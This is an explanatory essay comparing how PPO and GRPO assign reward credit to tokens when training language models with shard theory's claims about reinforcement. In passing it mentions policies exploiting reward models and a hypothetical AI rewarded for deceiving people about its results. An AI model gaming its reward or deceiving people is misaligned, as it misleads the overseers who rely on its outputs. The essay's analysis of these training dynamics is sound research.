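# Credit assignment in GRPO and PPO compared with shard theory's model of reinforcement

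## Background: training language models by reward, and shard theory

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of a learner's earlier decisions contributed to a later reward. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. The problem takes an extreme form in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), two widely used algorithms for training large language models, because they usually start from one score for an entire response.

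Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward in 2022, is an account of how people and trained AI systems come to have values. Its central idea is roughly that a reward strengthens the computations that led up to it, and that values build up over many such events. PPO and GRPO are a natural place to test that idea because their rules for turning a reward into changes in a network are published.

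### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce a response, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives probabilities to actions in a given situation, so a language model is a policy. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment for language models, the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Training changes the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine the policy.

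Most of what a language model can do comes from pretraining, in which developers adjust the weights so that the network predicts the next token in a large body of human writing. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes this as learning by imitation and illustrates its weakness with a racing game. A network that copied a good human player drove well until it drifted slightly off course. The player had rarely done this, so the network had few examples of how to recover, and its errors compounded until the car left the track. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and trains the model on its own attempts, including the bad ones.

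One complete attempt is called a rollout. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train a pretrained model on mathematics, programming and logic problems, without human-written solutions to copy. A template asked the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. This written reasoning is called chain of thought. It is part of the rollout, and the policy produces its tokens the same way it produces the answer's. For each question, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens, a limit it later doubled. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts.

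Each response received an outcome reward, a single score for the finished response. For mathematics problems, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For code, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the solution. A second reward, with equal weight, went to responses that kept to the required format. The reasoning itself was not graded. This training produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

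No program can check whether a reply to an ordinary request is helpful, so for these requests DeepSeek trained the later DeepSeek-R1 model with reward models, which are separate networks trained to output a score. It trained one on 66,000 pairs of responses in which one response was judged clearly better, and another on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek did not use reward models for reasoning problems, because a policy under long training tends to find responses that a reward model scores highly for the wrong reasons. Like an answer checker, though, a learned reward model gives the training algorithm one number for a whole response.

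Feng's *Training LLMs using RL* uses a story to illustrate how reward updates a model. A fifth-grader works through math problems, and a machine grades only the answer she writes in the blank. After each problem, a surgeon works out which small nudge to each neuron in her brain would make her more likely to write exactly what she just wrote. The surgeon applies those nudges if the answer was right and their opposites if it was wrong.

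For a language model this is a policy gradient, a training method that makes sampled actions more or less likely in proportion to a signal derived from reward. In its simplest form, the change in the weights after one rollout of $T$ tokens is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, while $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the policy gave that token. The expression beginning with $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how much a tiny increase in that weight would raise the token's log-probability. $A_t$ is the signal on the token, which in the most basic version is the rollout's reward. PPO and GRPO instead use an advantage, which measures how much better the result was than expected.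 A gradient step is one such change to the weights, in practice averaged over many rollouts.

The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier. The checker is outside the network, so the reward has no gradient to follow, and in the ordinary set-up the score never appears in the text the model reads. The reward determines whether the step makes the sampled tokens more or less likely, and how strongly. Everything else about the step depends on what the network computed while producing the rollout.

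### One score for ten thousand tokens

Suppose a model writes a 10,000-token solution to a competition problem. It spends the first 3,000 tokens on a substitution that leads nowhere, briefly notes the mistake, writes a working argument over the next 4,000 tokens, and uses the rest to check the result twice. The final answer is correct, so the checker returns 1. If a sign error near token 6,200 had made the final answer wrong, the checker would have returned 0, despite thousands of tokens of sound work. Neither score indicates which part of the solution caused the success or failure.

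Zhang gives response lengths ranging from about 500 tokens for school-level problems to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 averages roughly 23,000 on the 2025 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Agents that call tools and read the results over dozens of turns routinely pass 100,000 tokens. If such an agent makes one bad tool call on its third turn and the task fails, a method that scores only the whole episode penalises every later good call as heavily as the bad one.

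In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that when an attempt reaches the right answer, training raises the probability of every token in it, including the wrong turns. He compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw". That is hard to dispute as a description of what one rollout can teach, but it doesn't explain why such a crude method works. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME with rewards based only on final answers and formatting.

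The two factors for each token in the formula above correspond to two separate parts of credit assignment. Credit assignment across tokens distributes a rollout's score among its tokens, which sets the numbers $A_t$. In the example, it determines whether the abandoned substitution gets the same signal as the argument that worked. Credit assignment within the network is done by the gradient, which distributes a token's signal among the internal computations that produced the token. Many computations contribute to the probability of a token halfway through the working argument. Some may track the algebra or the grammar of the sentence, and others may implement a general habit of explaining each step. The token's signal doesn't identify which of these computations deserve credit.

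Researchers made this distinction long before language models. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish temporal credit assignment, which concerns actions spread out in time, from structural credit assignment, which concerns the individual parameters of a network, and their survey covers only the temporal kind. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) gives backpropagation, which computes the gradient by working backward from the output through the layers to every weight, as the standard example of structural credit assignment. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. It separates the evidence about reward, the credit that reaches each token, and the resulting change to the policy, but notes that a single algorithm may alter all three together. That caution applies here too, because all the tokens of a rollout pass through the same weights.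 Their contributions to the step add up, and one token's contribution can cancel another's.

The machine-learning literature on GRPO is mostly about credit across tokens. PPO estimates a separate signal for each token, whereas GRPO computes one for the whole rollout (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026), and many papers try to give GRPO a finer signal. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026), a typical example, criticises GRPO for giving all tokens the same signal whatever they contributed to the solution, and proposes giving more credit to steps whose results are used later in the reasoning. Zhang's survey sorts 69 papers by the unit that receives credit, which ranges from a single token to one agent in a team but is never a part of the network.

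Fewer studies look inside the network, and much of that work measures what changed after training is over. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven common algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, changed only a small share of a model's weights, sometimes as little as 5%. This shows where the model changed but not which computations grew stronger. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines the computations more directly by studying which internal features training creates, enhances or suppresses. It notes that most earlier analyses had graded only the model's outputs.

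Shard theory's claim concerns which computations a reward strengthens. This depends both on which tokens receive a signal and on how much the gradient from those tokens affects each computation. Even a perfect method for assigning credit across tokens would determine only the first of these factors.

### Shard theory

Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) began setting out the theory in July 2022 in *Shard Theory*, a series of essays on the forum LessWrong. The essay that gave the theory its name was about human values and followed on 4 September, according to LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoc, uses the example of friendship. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds, and the thoughts that led to the moment, such as the decision to meet up or to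 tell a joke, become stronger and more general. After enough such moments, the person has a "friendship-shard", which influences them to seek the friend's company whenever the friend is near. A shard is a computation that past reinforcement built and that influences decisions when certain contexts activate it. A person's values consist of a great many shards.

Shard theorists applied their ideas to AI at once. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever an AI agent drops trash into a can. He argues that the presses build up routines for spotting and binning trash, and give the agent no reason to start caring about the button. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) treats humans and artificial networks as cases of one theory. Daniel Filan, introducing Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), said the approach stresses what AI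 training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. The learners in these examples have bodies, or something close to it. Udell's is a newborn with a randomly wired cortex who happens to get a lollipop into its mouth. A pretrained language model is very different because it has learned from a vast amount of text before its first reward, and Turner acknowledged in his essay that he had not analysed that case. A note from September 2023 lists PPO among the algorithms the essay covers. The theory took shape before DeepSeek and others used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length in writing.

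The comparison matters because shard theory is meant to predict which values a network learns from a given schedule of reinforcement. Udell's stated aim was to let developers choose a schedule that produces more of the values they want, though Udell thought the attempt would probably fail and judged the rival accounts no better supported. Any such prediction depends on a claim about what a single reward does to the learner. That claim is guesswork for the brain, and Udell could only suggest crude rules that the reward circuitry might follow. But the rule for training a language model is public, and researchers can compare the network before and after applying it.

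If PPO and GRPO strengthen the computations that earned the reward, the friendship story applies to language models with little change. If they also strengthen whatever else was running at the time, a model rewarded for correct proofs may pick up dispositions unrelated to proving anything, and a forecast of its values has to include them. Either kind of strengthening could explain a change seen in DeepSeek's run. The checker never scored the word "wait", yet at one point in training the model suddenly began to use it far more often in its reasoning. Stopping to reconsider may have helped the model reach correct answers, but the word would also have become more frequent if it had merely appeared alongside something else that helped.

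## What shard theory says reinforcement does

Shard theorists have given more than one answer to whether a reward strengthens only what helped to earn it. In the 2022 essay, Turner originally called reward "the antecedent-computation-reinforcer" and then said that reward reinforces the computations that produced it. The first claim covers anything that came before the reward, including the word "wait" in a successful response, whereas the second covers that word only if it helped to earn the reward. Turner changed the wording again in November 2022, to a claim about actions and situations.

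### The pizza and the trash can

Turner, who developed the idea in conversations with Pope, explains it with the example of going out for pizza with friends after work. The taste of a bite triggers a reward in your brain. Several thoughts and decisions led to that bite. You expected to enjoy your friends' company, and you knew the shop was nearby. A motor routine took out your wallet once you had ordered at the register. Other routines made you raise the slice to your mouth because you were hungry and it was yours, and bite into it because it was close and you weren't already chewing. Credit assignment identifies which of these thoughts and decisions were responsible for the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. Turner expects it to reinforce many of them.

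Shard theory treats an expectation about friends, a fact about the neighbourhood and some near-reflexes all as computations that a reward can strengthen. Several of them are rules with a trigger, which is why the phrase "similar situations" matters. For example, strengthening the routine for taking out a wallet should change behaviour at cash registers but not elsewhere.

The effect of the reward also depends on what the diner was thinking. Turner imagines someone who spends the evening anticipating how rewarding the pizza will be. The outward behaviour and the reward are the same, but credit assignment now strengthens thoughts about reward, and the diner becomes a little more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Turner notes in a footnote that this effect is limited, because even this diner had to think about the shop and the food, and those thoughts get some of the credit too.

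Turner applies the same idea to machines with the example of a trash-collecting agent that gets reward when someone presses a button. Just before the press, the agent has been processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the press strengthens heuristics such as "if the trash detector fires near the centre of the visual field, grab the trash with this motor routine". Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people, because it normally means something pleasant that the recipient wants, and proposes "cognition-updater" instead. Turner also concludes that the agent won't come to care about the button, but this conclusion needs extra assumptions about what agents think during training.

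Both stories depend on a guess about what the learner was computing, since nobody looked inside the agent for a trash heuristic. Turner concedes that describing imaginary gradient updates in English is risky, and defends it only as better than the usual picture of a learner that maximises reward.

### Three claims under one name

Suppose the diner hummed a tune from the office to the last slice, though the humming did not help get the pizza. Does the reward reinforce the humming too?

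In the precedence version, reward strengthens whatever was active beforehand, so the humming grows stronger along with the decision to go out. The learning algorithm needs only some trace of recent activity. This version also predicts that learners will pick up many habits that don't contribute to reward, at least for a while.

In the responsibility version, credit assignment finds the thoughts that brought about the reward and strengthens them, leaving the humming unchanged. The pizza story and the friendship example from CHAI both use this version. It is a much more demanding claim, because the algorithm needs some way to distinguish thoughts that caused the reward from thoughts that were merely present. Turner writes that credit assignment "judges" thoughts responsible, but the essay does not specify a procedure for doing so.

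In shard theory, reward reinforces the learner's own computations, which may be very different from an observer's description of the behaviour. One reader of the essay on human values worried that rewarding an AI for making people wrongly believe it had saved a life would build a tendency to deceive. A co-author replied that the reward would strengthen whatever subroutines had produced the behaviour, and that these need not have anything to do with deception. For example, the network may have produced the false belief by running something closer to "describe the outcome in confident terms".

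The action version is only the claim that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. It doesn't specify what happens to the humming or any other particular computation, because many different internal changes, including the formation of a new circuit, would make a person more likely to go out for pizza. For a policy-gradient method, this version is close to true by construction, though the effects of many tokens can interfere. But we can predict very little about values from it, since two networks could become equally likely to write a correct proof and differ in everything else the training had strengthened.

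### The edit of November 2022

Turner's essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that preceded it. In a note dated 15 November 2022, Turner wrote that this is not true in general, because reward can do more than strengthen what already exists. The revised essay says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, and so "chisels cognitive grooves" into the agent.

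Before the change, Turner's argument was a deduction. An agent that never thinks about reward before receiving it has no reward-directed computations for credit assignment to strengthen, so it will not become a reward optimizer. In the revised text, Turner allows another route. A network might already represent the prediction that pizza will be rewarding, and separately contain the routine for taking out a wallet. Credit assignment could connect the two into a new motivational circuit, even though the prediction had never driven the routine before. Turner still thinks the most direct way to become a reward optimizer is to already make decisions for the sake of reward, but his conclusion is now a judgement about which outcome is more likely.

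The revision was incomplete. Near its end, the essay still says that reward reinforces the computations that lead to it, which is the responsibility version. The pizza passage says that reward both reinforces earlier thoughts and creates new ones, such as a resolution not to buy pizza when nearly full. A reader can find support for all three versions in the current text, and can easily defend the action version while drawing conclusions that need one of the others.

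Turner gives a reason in a footnote why they might often agree in practice. Turner writes that the claim that reward reinforces existing thoughts is ultimately about how updates depend on the network's existing weights. It should be easier to extend an abstraction the learner already has than to build one from nothing. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals in general.

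The footnote ties this to the neural tangent kernel, a tool for working out how training on one input changes a network's response to another. Suppose a small policy-gradient step, with signal $A$ and step size $\eta$, makes the response $y$ more likely in context $x$. To a first approximation, the change in the log-probability of some other response $y'$ in context $x'$ is

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \;\approx\; \eta\, A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

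The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is large when both responses depend on the same weights in the same direction, and near zero when they share little. The kernel consists of these dot products, and its eigenvalues indicate how quickly the network can learn different patterns of behaviour. Turner adds that the kernel seems to adapt during training, so a network learns things faster when they resemble what it has already learned.

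This is a reasonable argument for a tendency. It explains why a reward for fleeing a bear might change the response to other animals, and why the existing weights matter so much. It doesn't show that the shared weights correspond to anything a person would call a thought, because a large dot product could come from a shared habit of phrasing as well as from a common concept.

### What the theory assumes about the brain

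Pope and Turner's essay on human values assumes three things about the brain. First, the cortex starts with roughly random local wiring, although genes may fix its large-scale layout. Second, the brain constantly trains itself by predicting what it will sense and think next. Third, it also does reinforcement learning, driven by a hard-wired reward system in the brainstem and midbrain. Pope and Turner suspect that the basic reinforcement rule is crude, and that people reliably learn smarter ways of assigning credit on top of it.

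Pope and Turner expect the brain's reward circuits to be crude because genes cannot refer to concepts the brain has yet to learn. Someone who sends a drunken text message may later feel embarrassed, and the embarrassment seems to act as a penalty. Our ancestors never sent text messages, so evolution cannot have built a circuit to detect bad ones. Pope and Turner admit that they don't know how the brain computes such a penalty. They reason instead from a simpler circuit that gives a reward when the taste buds detect sugar and the body is hungry.

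Shard theory defines context as the learner's internal state. A circuit in the brain receives signals only from other parts of the brain, so whether it fires depends on that state, which the outside situation influences. Two people at the same cash register can be in different contexts if one is thinking about lunch and the other about a debt. The counterpart in a language model is the activity inside the network as it computes a token. That activity depends on the preceding text, but two very different texts may produce similar activity in some part of the network, so a computation reinforced on one could also run on the other.

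Shard theory's assumptions do not explain all animal behavior. One reader pointed to mothers who groom and tend their first newborn without practice, and to salt-deprived rats that are drawn to signals of extremely salty water. A shard theory proponent conceded that theories with more hard-wiring predict both cases better than a version of shard theory built only on reinforcement and prediction. These cases weaken shard theory as an account of human values. They matter less for language models, which have no inherited drives, though pretraining gives them many dispositions before they receive any reward.

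Recent work on mice gives some support to the idea of a simple base rule. Dopamine neurons are thought to signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the one it expected. The Transmitter reports that, in an October 2025 preprint, Uchida's team traced this calculation largely to a circuit of two types of neurons. A neuroscientist outside the team told the outlet that reward learning may not need higher-order computation. But a simple circuit for computing the error does not explain how the brain selects which connections to change in response, and shard theory's claim is about that selection.

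### Udell's crude rule and the argument over it

Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, proposes a candidate for the crude rule: a reward strengthens every computation that ran during the previous 30 seconds, except those that were already running just before that. The exception filters out constant background activity. Everything else that changed in the window gets credit, including the reach that brought the lollipop to the baby's mouth and any stray twitch along the way. A strengthened computation is then more likely to run when the inputs that trigger it are present.

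This is the precedence version with a filter, and Udell accepts that it does "splash damage" to random movements. The damage should stay small because a twitch is unrelated to where the lollipops are. It will precede bad outcomes as well as good ones, so the rule will sometimes strengthen it and sometimes weaken it, leaving at most a tic. A habit of reaching for bright red discs, by contrast, repeatedly leads to sugar. It can also combine with other habits. If loud crying brings the red disc within reach, the rule credits the crying and the reaching together, and a larger shard begins to form.

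Udell's argument connects the precedence version to the responsibility version. A rule that cannot distinguish causes from things that were merely present may still favour the causes over the course of many rewards, because they precede reward more reliably. But if something always accompanies success, no amount of repetition will let the rule distinguish it from a cause. Udell partly accepts this result and predicts that simple learners will internalise many proxies for reward, since any proxy that brings in a little extra reinforcement gains some influence.

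In the comments, one reader objected that the brain seems to assign credit fairly well. Udell asked in reply how a hard-wired pleasure trigger that can't reason about causes could strengthen only the computations that led to the pleasure, and not those that merely happened to be running. Another reader thought more experience would solve the problem, because noise averages out and people eventually meet situations in which the true cause is clear. That reader also suggested that the brainstem scores thoughts as well as outcomes. Udell doubted this second suggestion because the brainstem can detect sugar on the tongue but has no easy way to read a thought.

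Neuroscience does not settle the matter. In a 2024 University of Edinburgh seminar abstract, *Unlocking efficient credit assignment in the brain*, Rui Ponte Costa wrote that the brain assigns credit to billions of synapses "remarkably well", but that how it does so is an unsolved mystery. Costa's own model uses features of real neurons to approximate deep-learning algorithms. Assigning credit among synapses is structural credit assignment, whereas Udell's 30-second window is mostly a guess about temporal credit assignment, and a brain could be very good at one and bad at the other.

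A commenter on Udell's overview gives an example of accurate but unhelpful blame. After testing positive for COVID and facing isolation alone, the commenter noticed a reluctance to take tests. The test was part of the reason for the isolation, so a process that assigns credit to causes would identify it. A process can therefore meet the responsibility version's standard and still strengthen or weaken the wrong thing from the learner's point of view.

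Udell's largest open puzzle is that people appear to get better at assigning credit as they age. They learn from old mistakes by thinking about them, sometimes long afterwards and with no new reward or penalty. If hard-wired circuits assign all the credit, becoming wiser shouldn't change how they do it. One commenter shared Pope and Turner's suspicion that sophisticated credit assignment develops from a simple innate form. Another doubted that there was much to explain and guessed that a 40-year-old would do no better than an 18-year-old at working out causes in an unfamiliar computer game. On that view, people gain a better model of the world as they age but assign credit by the same rule.

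When GRPO trains a language model, the update rule stays the same for the whole run. The model can change what it computes before a reward, including how carefully it reasons about its own errors, but not the rule that turns the reward into new weights. PPO comes a little closer to learned credit assignment because it trains a second network to predict the reward.

### Does the theory predict anything of its own?

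Fabien Roger, a researcher who commented on the essay on human values, asked what the talk of shards adds. Roger compared the theory to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. An encoder turns the input into an internal representation. One output network uses this representation to choose actions and learns by something close to prediction, while another uses it to estimate value and learns from sparse, hard-coded rewards. Shard theory seems to replace the value network with a collection of shards. But neural networks routinely learn to respond differently in different contexts, so Roger would expect the same behaviour if the value function were simply a neural network. It is then unclear whether "shard" is a convenient way to describe such networks or a claim that they have one kind of internal structure and lack others. Roger could think of one possible difference, that self-reflection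 might be hard for parts of a value network, but judged it weak because people don't do much of that either.

When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, one shard theorist replied that the theory is easiest to refute through its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain does not do reinforcement learning. Direct tests on people are hard because a person's shards should depend closely on a history of rewards that no experimenter has recorded. A comment on Udell's overview gives the example of experiments in which people obey cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Shard theory explains this by past rewards for deferring to people like him, but it would have trouble explaining why people became unusually obedient around chihuahuas, if that happened.

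That example rules out the idea that people simply have arbitrary values. It doesn't answer Roger's objection, because a value network trained on the same history would also favour deference to the man in the lab coat. Critics made the related complaint that the theory wasn't new. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper on AI systems that develop goals of their own, had already made the reinforcement of computations that precede reward central to its account of deception, according to a co-author who replied to Turner. At the end of 2022 the theory still had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. Turner has acknowledged that calling it a theory may have been a mistake.

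Roger's objection carries over to language models with a small change. GRPO trains no value network, so any shards would have to be in the policy, and the rival description becomes "the policy is a neural network". Where shard theory can still say something extra is in its account of the update. A neural network could in principle learn context-dependent behaviour from many kinds of training rule, and the theory commits itself to some facts about what a reward changes. Turner believed that the choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm should not matter for the claim that reward reshapes cognition, provided the algorithm uses reward to compute local updates. The stronger versions of the claim ask for considerably more:

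1. The algorithm turns each reward into a small change to the learner's existing weights.
2. Among the steps that came before a reward, it strengthens those that contributed more than those that merely came earlier.
3. Within a step, it strengthens the computations that produced the action more than the others that were running.
4. A strengthened computation becomes more likely to run in internal states like the one in which it earned the reward, and much less so in unrelated states.
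5. New behaviour grows mostly out of computations the learner already has.
6. Over many rewards, the strengthening of bystanders cancels out, while the strengthening of contributors accumulates.

The action version needs little beyond the first premise. The responsibility version also needs premises 2 and 3, that the algorithm finds the right steps and the right computations within them. If an algorithm fails to do this on individual responses, a defender of shard theory can still use Udell's argument and rely on premise 6, that repetition separates what helped to earn reward from what was merely present. Training would then still build values from what helped, as long as what was merely present varies enough from one success to the next for its effects to cancel.

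## How PPO and GRPO turn one reward into a signal for every token

Whether a language model's training fits shard theory's responsibility version depends first on the signal $A_t$ that each token receives. GRPO computes one signal for a whole rollout, while PPO computes a separate one for each token. How well PPO's signals identify the tokens that helped depends on its settings and on the accuracy of a second network.

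### From expected reward to a gradient

Both algorithms try to raise the policy's expected reward, which is the average score over all possible responses, weighted by how likely the policy is to write them:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$$

The sum covers every text the model could write, so no computer can evaluate it. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way around this. Calculus gives the identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting it turns the gradient of the sum into an average over responses sampled from the policy:

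$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x, y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

The inner sum runs over tokens because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The REINFORCE algorithm (Williams, 1992) estimates this average from a batch of rollouts, using the score $R$ as the signal on every token.

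With scores of 0 and 1, REINFORCE ignores failures and pushes up every token of every success, even on a problem that the model already solves every time. The estimate is right on average but very noisy. Subtracting a baseline can reduce the noise without changing the average. Whatever the weights are, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. A number $b$ that depends only on the text so far, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, therefore drops out. If $p_a$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $a$ after that text, the baseline's average contribution is

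$$\sum_a p_a\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_a \;=\; b \sum_a \nabla_\theta p_a \;=\; 0$$

This leaves the designer free to choose a baseline. Two algorithms can take the same step on average and still assign very different signals to the tokens of one rollout.

A natural baseline is the value $V(s_t)$, the reward to expect if the policy carries on from $s_t$. When the score is 0 or 1, the value is the probability of success. The advantage of a token is the expected reward after writing it minus the value before. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so for every token but the last, the advantage is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. A token's true advantage is therefore how much it changed the chance of success. This is a fairly exact statement, for tokens, of what credit assignment is meant to find in the responsibility version. Nobody can compute $V$ exactly, so PPO and GRPO have to estimate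 it.

### PPO's critic

PPO trains a critic $V_\phi$, a second network that predicts the final reward from the text so far. In *T1* (2026), a report on training an agent to work in a computer terminal, the critic has the same architecture as the policy, except that a single-number output replaces the layer that predicts words. Training moves the critic's predictions towards the scores that rollouts receive.

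PPO then looks at how the prediction changes from one token to the next. This change is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, which is zero everywhere but the last token if there is only an outcome reward. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Developers usually set it to 1 for language models, since every response ends. The TD error is then the change in predicted reward when the model wrote that token. No text remains after the last token, so the error there is the actual score minus the last prediction.

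With a perfect critic, the TD error equals the token's true advantage. Real critics make mistakes, so PPO usually blends each TD error with the ones that follow it, using generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\, \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, a token receives only its own TD error. At $\lambda = 1$ (with $\gamma = 1$), the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $R - V_\phi(s_t)$, the actual score minus the critic's prediction just before the token. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the effect of the critic's mistakes on the policy, but it makes the signal noisier because the actual score also depends on the randomness in the tokens sampled afterwards.

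The choice of $\lambda$ matters a great deal on long responses. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a TD error 200 tokens later has less than 1/20,000 of its original weight, so the opening of a long solution gets almost no signal from the final score except through the critic's predictions. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) adapts $\lambda$ to the rollout length $H$, using $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the actual outcome has a weight of about 0.51 in the first token's signal on any long rollout. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight is about 0.00005. *T1* sets both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1.

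### GRPO's group of rollouts

GRPO does without a critic. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, scores each one, and compares each score $R_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets a signal of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation boosts rare outcomes. If only one of the 16 were correct, its signal would be about 3.87. Without the division, a correct rollout would get 0.94 in that case and 0.75 when four are correct. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits the division because it reweights groups by how much their rewards vary, as Wei and colleagues explain. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains models for social interaction, proves that GRPO's step points in the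 same direction as the true policy gradient, up to an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/G$ as the group size $G$ grows.

The formula for $\hat{A}_i$ has an index for the rollout but none for the token. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, state as a theorem that every token in a rollout receives the same advantage when the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma = 1$. No reward arrives along the way, so the reward still to come is $R_i$ at every position, and GRPO subtracts the same group mean from it each time. The result depends on both the constant return and the constant baseline. PPO can use the same outcome reward, but its baseline changes from token to token, so its advantages do too.

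Mishra and colleagues also show that the advantages in a group always sum to zero, since each is a deviation from the group's mean reward. A rollout's signal therefore depends on the other rollouts in its group. Without the division by the standard deviation, a correct response gets 0.94 if the other 15 failed and only 0.06 if 14 of them succeeded. With graded scores, a response can earn a positive reward and still become less likely because the group's average was higher. Shard theory's stories don't include this comparison. In the pizza example the taste is reinforcing by itself, whereas in GRPO a reward strengthens a response only if it beats what the same policy usually gets on the same prompt. PPO makes a similar comparison, using the critic's prediction, and so do dopamine neurons if they signal reward prediction error.

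If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. If a model always solves an easy problem, the reward doesn't strengthen any of the computations behind its answers, even after thousands of correct rollouts. The reward also has no effect on a problem the model always fails. The model learns only from prompts on which the current policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the set of useful prompts changes as the model improves.

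Rewards that arrive partway through a task cause a different problem. In Mishra and colleagues' version of GRPO, the prompt's baseline is subtracted from the total reward at every step, so a late step gets credit for rewards that came before it. They call this a bias that grows with each step. Shen and colleagues show that earlier rewards cancel on average and only add noise, so the error affects the signal on each step but not the average gradient.

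Other critic-free methods change the baseline but still use the same signal for every token in a response. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, and ReMax compares it with the reward of a response generated by always picking the most likely token. Shen and colleagues say both methods differ from GRPO in their baseline and in not dividing by $\sigma$.

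In GRPO's original objective, the weight of each token depends on the length of the response. The objective averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so if a 1,000-token and a 10,000-token response have the same advantage, each token in the longer one counts for a tenth as much. Tokens within the same response still have equal weight.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

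Collecting rollouts takes a lot of compute, so both algorithms can take several gradient steps on one batch, during which the policy drifts away from the version that generated the rollouts. To correct for this, they multiply each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and they clip that ratio. With a typical threshold of 0.2, a token's positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once the token has become 20% more likely than when it was sampled, and a negative advantage stops contributing once the token has become 20% less likely. A KL penalty also discourages the policy from moving far from a frozen reference model, usually the one that training started from. PPO normally subtracts this penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO includes it in the objective as a separate term. Clipping and the penalty can make the update differ between tokens,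 but neither indicates which tokens helped earn the reward.

### A response of three tokens

Suppose a response has three tokens. The first is filler that doesn't affect the result. The second is the key step, which the model gets right with probability 1/4. The third is an afterword, which comes too late to affect the result. In this rollout, the model gets the key step right and the score is 1.

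The chance of success is 0.25 before the response starts and stays there through the filler. The key step raises it to 1, and it stays at 1 through the afterword. The table compares the signals from GRPO and PPO. It assumes that GRPO's group mean is exactly 0.25, that GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and that PPO has a perfect critic and $\gamma = 1$.

| Token | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | GRPO | PPO, λ = 1 | PPO, λ = 0 |
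|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Key step | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Afterword | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

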